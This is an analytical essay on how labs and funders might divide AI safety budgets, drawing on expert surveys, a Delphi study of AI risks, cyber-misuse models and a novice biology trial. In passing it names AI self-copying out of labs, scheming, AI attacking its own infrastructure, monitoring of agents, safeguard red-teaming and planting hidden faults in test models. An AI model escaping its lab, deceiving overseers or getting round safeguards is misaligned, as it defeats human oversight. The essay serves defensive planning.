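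| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
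| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

Four of the five are ways to find out what models can or will be able to do. This work could supply some of the missing quantities, but a test lowers the risk only if someone changes a decision because of the result.

The survey also lists nine areas that the experts considered important but harder to advance with $10 million. Six involve security engineering, such as controlling access to models (importance 4.75, tractability 2.75), stopping a model from copying itself out of the lab (4.00 and 2.75) and protecting weights and encryption keys (4.50 and 3.25). The other three concern how models reason, how to extract their knowledge, and how to train strong models with help from weaker ones.

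These scores do not show that the areas are intractable. A score of 3 is neutral, and only access control and self-copying fell below it. The question also covers only one level of funding, so an area that needs $100 million before it achieves anything would get the same low score as one where no amount of money helps. O'Brien and colleagues think the security areas need larger programmes lasting two to five years. A charity with $10 million could reasonably leave them to others, but a frontier lab or a government should not do so based on these scores.

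The exact order means little when so few people rated each area. If one of the four people who rated the tractability of forecasting had scored it two points lower, forecasting's promise score would have dropped to 18.75 and forecasting would have ranked fifth. Researchers may also favour the areas they work in. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this.

### When the most important work is not the best value

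A later exercise, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), listed priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. It began with interviews, and then 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities at a workshop. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combines importance, effort and how much others are already doing. Effort includes both money and the difficulty of coordinating organisations.

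| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | A shared collection of security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects models while they run | A framework for managing the risks of AI agents |
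| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how an AI could attack the systems that run it |

Only two priorities are in the top ten of both lists. Information sharing is second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and the framework for AI agents is tenth and fourth. Irregular, the security company that worked on the paper with the research organisation RAND, explains why the lists differ in its summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026). The most cost-effective projects are basic shared tools that the field still lacks, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

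A funder should pay for the cheap projects first, since they use up little of the budget, and then compare the expensive ones with each other. Spending everything on the cost-effective list isn't necessarily justified, because the value of extra funding can fall. A collection of guidance, for example, may be excellent value for its first $1 million and hardly improve with another $20 million.

Both panels considered hardware protection for running models valuable and difficult, which matters to labs. O'Brien's specialists gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, and Gekker's panel ranked it fourth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

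Some of the authors also have a financial interest in the results, because Irregular sells red-teaming and security audits, and specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that it had influenced the recommendations. A funder might still want a panel with no such interests to rescore that item.

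### Catastrophe with and without mitigation

The largest of these exercises, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers society's risks from AI as a whole. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm of various sizes by 2030. They first assumed that nobody made any new effort against the risk, and then that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

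The difference between the two answers is a rough estimate of what effort would achieve. The table shows this difference for the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to rights or democracy. The second figure for false information and the first for environmental harm come from the news site PPC Land.

| Risk | No new effort | Pragmatic efforts | Fall in percentage points | Rough share of the risk removed |
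|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 40% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 30% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 60% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, starts below several other risks but has one of the largest falls with effort. Under the marginal-returns view, it could therefore deserve more effort than its starting level suggests. Environmental harm could deserve less, since effort seems to reduce it least.

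These falls do not measure marginal returns, though, because nobody told the experts what the efforts would consist of or cost. If the efforts against dangerous capabilities cost twice as much as those against power centralisation, a dollar would do more good against power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues add that a large fall might not mean further work is especially effective, because the mitigations may already be under way or the risk may have had more room to fall. They say their study does not establish how easy each risk is to reduce. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, which presents the results online, nevertheless orders the risks by how much mitigations reduce their average severity, and a reader could easily mistake that order for a list of spending priorities.

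The size of the loss is just as uncertain. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophes, but at $10 million per death, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The research group MIT FutureTech notes that experts were to use the highest level of severity when several kinds of harm were possible, so an estimate of 12% may mostly reflect financial losses for one risk and deaths for another.

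The risks also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Slowing a race might therefore prevent some of the disasters in the other rows, and adding up the falls in risk across rows would count those disasters twice. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the probabilities into a single figure.

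### How expert error affects a budget

There are good reasons to think the Delphi estimates are too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. People worried about AI may also be more willing to answer a long survey about its risks. The team invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey.

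But an error that scales every threat's expected loss by the same factor wouldn't change the best split of a fixed budget. If all the expected losses in the three-threat example were really a tenth as large as estimated, every marginal return would also fall to a tenth, and A, B and C would get the same effort as before. The lab might then shrink the whole budget.

Errors that differ between threats distort a ranking more than errors shared by all of them, and the Delphi study is vulnerable to them because experts rated severity only in their own fields. Suppose misalignment specialists predict twice the reduction that mitigation would actually achieve, while power centralisation specialists make no such error. The true reduction for misalignment would then be 4 points instead of 8, below the 7 points for power centralisation, and their ranking would reverse.

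The estimates are also subject to sampling error. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for power centralisation from 12.1% to 24.8%, so the experts' answers don't clearly show which is higher. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for mistakes that most of those experts share.

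The wording of a question can change the ranking too. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it was only twentieth by estimated severity. A lab could reasonably use these surveys to decide which threats to examine more closely, but it would be unwise to move a large part of its budget because of a difference of two or three points.

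### Building an estimate step by step

Asking for one probability of catastrophe forces an expert to combine many guesses at once. Murray and colleagues separate them. For misuse, they calculate the expected harm in a year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. The categories they use for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of plausible ones that represent the rest.
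2. Break each scenario into events that an expert can estimate separately, such as getting into a network and then installing malicious software.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
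6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, over and over, to get a range for the total harm.

For example, suppose ten gangs each make 20 attempts a year. An attempt has to pass three stages, with a 50%, 20% and 10% chance of passing each, so 1% of attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $5 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of passing the second stage from 20% to 40%, the expected harm rises to $40 million a year.

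This model could show a defender where AI has changed the risk, but it doesn't yet show where to spend. Halving the chance at any one of the three stages would halve the total harm, whether that chance is 50% or 10%. The defender should work on the stage whose chance is cheapest to halve, and identifying it requires a response curve for each stage, showing how the chance changes with spending.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine models of cyberattacks. It finds that AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, speeds them up and lets attackers reach more targets, but that the mechanism differs from model to model. Limits on how many requests an account can make would help most where AI mainly increases the number of attempts. Where AI mainly helps attackers with one difficult stage, strengthening defences at that stage may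 be a better use of money.

The estimates in these models still come largely from judgment. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, and he objected to all three. They also had AI models play experts, and estimates based on two different benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Both results suggest that the estimates are not arbitrary, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

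The method can also take experts up to a month of part-time work per model. It probably understates the danger when a few rare attacks do most of the damage, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme cases separately. It also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. If halving the chance of success also persuaded half the attackers to quit, the harm would fall by three quarters, but a model that kept the number of attackers fixed would show a fall of only half.

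### A trial with 153 novices

Experiments can replace some of these guesses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. In the trial, help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

This matters for spending because a safeguard can't prevent more harm than the model would add. If novices do no better with AI than without it, a filter that stops them from using it prevents no harm. The trial is therefore evidence for spending less on keeping novices away from mid-2025 models and more on other threats.

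However, the evidence is weaker than "no significant difference" may suggest. Suppose 5% of novices would finish the tasks without AI, and the trial split its participants evenly between the two groups. By a standard calculation, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised their success rate to roughly 20%. A perfect safeguard would then remove 15 percentage points of risk, compared with only 1 point if AI raised the rate to 6%. A trial of this size could easily miss a difference that matters a great deal to the budget.

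The result also covers only novices doing laboratory work. An expert might gain more from AI, or a group might use it for planning and buying materials. And the models have changed since mid-2025. Murray and colleagues note that studies like this are expensive, apply to particular models and soon go out of date. A lab shouldn't use the 2026 result to cut protection on its newest model, but it could use the same study design to test that model.

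### What a test is worth

Another trial would use effort that could go into protection, so deciding whether to run it is part of dividing the budget. The value of information is how much the expected loss would fall if the lab learned an uncertain quantity before dividing its budget.

In the three-threat example, C got none of the 30 units of effort because its k was only 0.005. Suppose instead that C's k is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.05. At 0.05, each unit of effort removes about 5% of the remaining loss from C, and C should get most of the budget.

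| When the lab divides the budget | Effort on A, B, C | Loss if k is 0.005 | Loss if k is 0.05 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without knowing k | 12.9, 1.6, 15.5 | 268.0 | 175.0 | 221.5 |
| After learning that k is 0.005 | 18.0, 12.0, 0 | 249.5 | – | 209.9 |
| After learning that k is 0.05 | 10.0, 0, 20.0 | – | 170.4 | 209.9 |

Learning k first lowers the average loss by 11.6, from 221.5 to 209.9. If the test costs 4 units, the lab has 26 left and the average loss is about 221.3, almost the same as without the test. The lab should therefore pay up to about 4 of its 30 units, or 13% of the budget, to learn k.

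A less reliable test is worth much less. If the test is right only four times in five, the lab has to hedge regardless of the result, and the average loss falls by only about 3.2, which is worth a little over 1 unit.

Some information isn't worth anything at all. If k could only be 0.005 or 0.008, the first unit of effort on C would save at most 1.6. The lab's last unit on A and B saves 1.65, so it would leave C alone either way. The same is true if k is known to be 0.005 and the lab is unsure whether the expected loss from C is 100 or 300, because the first unit on C would then save at most 1.5. In this case, a long debate about how bad C would be can't change the plan, while a cheap test of whether anyone can reduce it might.

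Murray and colleagues similarly suggest using their models to find which uncertain estimate most affects the total. A lab should also ask whether any plausible value for that estimate would lead it to move people or money.

### Studies that could move money

Existing red-team tests of safeguards are hard to compare across threats because testers choose what to attack, and the best testers may all choose the same thing. A lab could instead randomly assign testers and hours to threats such as weapons, fraud and theft. It could also give testers different versions of each safeguard, some with an extra month of work, without telling them which version they had.

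Suppose testers take 20 hours to get help with a weapon from the ordinary version and 30 hours from one with an extra month of safeguard work. For fraud, the times are 4 and 12 hours. If half of real attackers give up each time the necessary effort doubles, the extra month would stop a third of the remaining weapons attacks or two thirds of the remaining fraud. With expected losses of $18 million from weapons and $5 million from fraud, the month would save $6 million if spent on weapons and about $3.3 million if spent on fraud. The lab should then spend its next month of work on weapons, even though the fraud safeguard improved more. This answer depends heavily on the assumption about when attackers give up, so the lab should check whether another reasonable assumption would reverse it.

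For common misuse such as scams, a lab could introduce a new filter on randomly chosen accounts first. If one account in 1,000 would otherwise run a scam, about 47,000 accounts in each group would be enough to detect reliably that the filter halves that rate. To find out whether scammers move to unfiltered accounts, the lab could filter 20% of accounts in some regions and 80% in others. If scams are more common among unfiltered accounts in the 80% regions, scammers are probably moving. The lab could use the result to decide whether to improve the filter or spend the money on identifying the people behind the accounts.

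The novice trial could be repeated with three groups: one with only the internet, one with a current model and its safeguards, and one with the same model without safeguards. All would work on harmless tasks that need skills similar to those for biological misuse. The gap between the internet group and the group without safeguards would show how much danger the model could add, and the gap between the two AI groups would show how much of that the safeguards remove. If the model adds little, the lab can move effort to other risks until the next model. If it adds a lot and the safeguards remove little, biological misuse should get more of the budget.

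To test whether two filters share weaknesses, a lab could try the same 100 attacks on each separately. If each lets 10 through and they fail independently, about one attack should get through both. If five get through both, the filters probably share weaknesses, and the lab should fund a different type of barrier rather than more filters of that kind. This study needs no information about real attackers and could take a few days.

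**Planting faults in test models.** Some experts in O'Brien's survey suggested building models with known hidden faults and having teams look for them. A lab could vary how many hours each team gets and plot the share of faults found against time. If the share is still rising steeply at the longest time, more staff would help. If it has levelled off, the lab probably needs a new method. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in training, so the results would be more useful for comparing methods than for estimating the chance that a real model is safe.

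For harms that can't be studied by experiment, such as power centralisation, labs and governments will still depend on judgment. Saeri and colleagues propose a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable different mitigations are. The study should name specific measures and ask experts to estimate the risk at two or more budgets, such as $10 million and $100 million, to show part of how risk changes with spending. It could also ask some experts, chosen at random, about fields other than their own. If specialists consistently expect more from work in their own field than informed outsiders do, a funder would know how far to discount their estimates before comparing fields.
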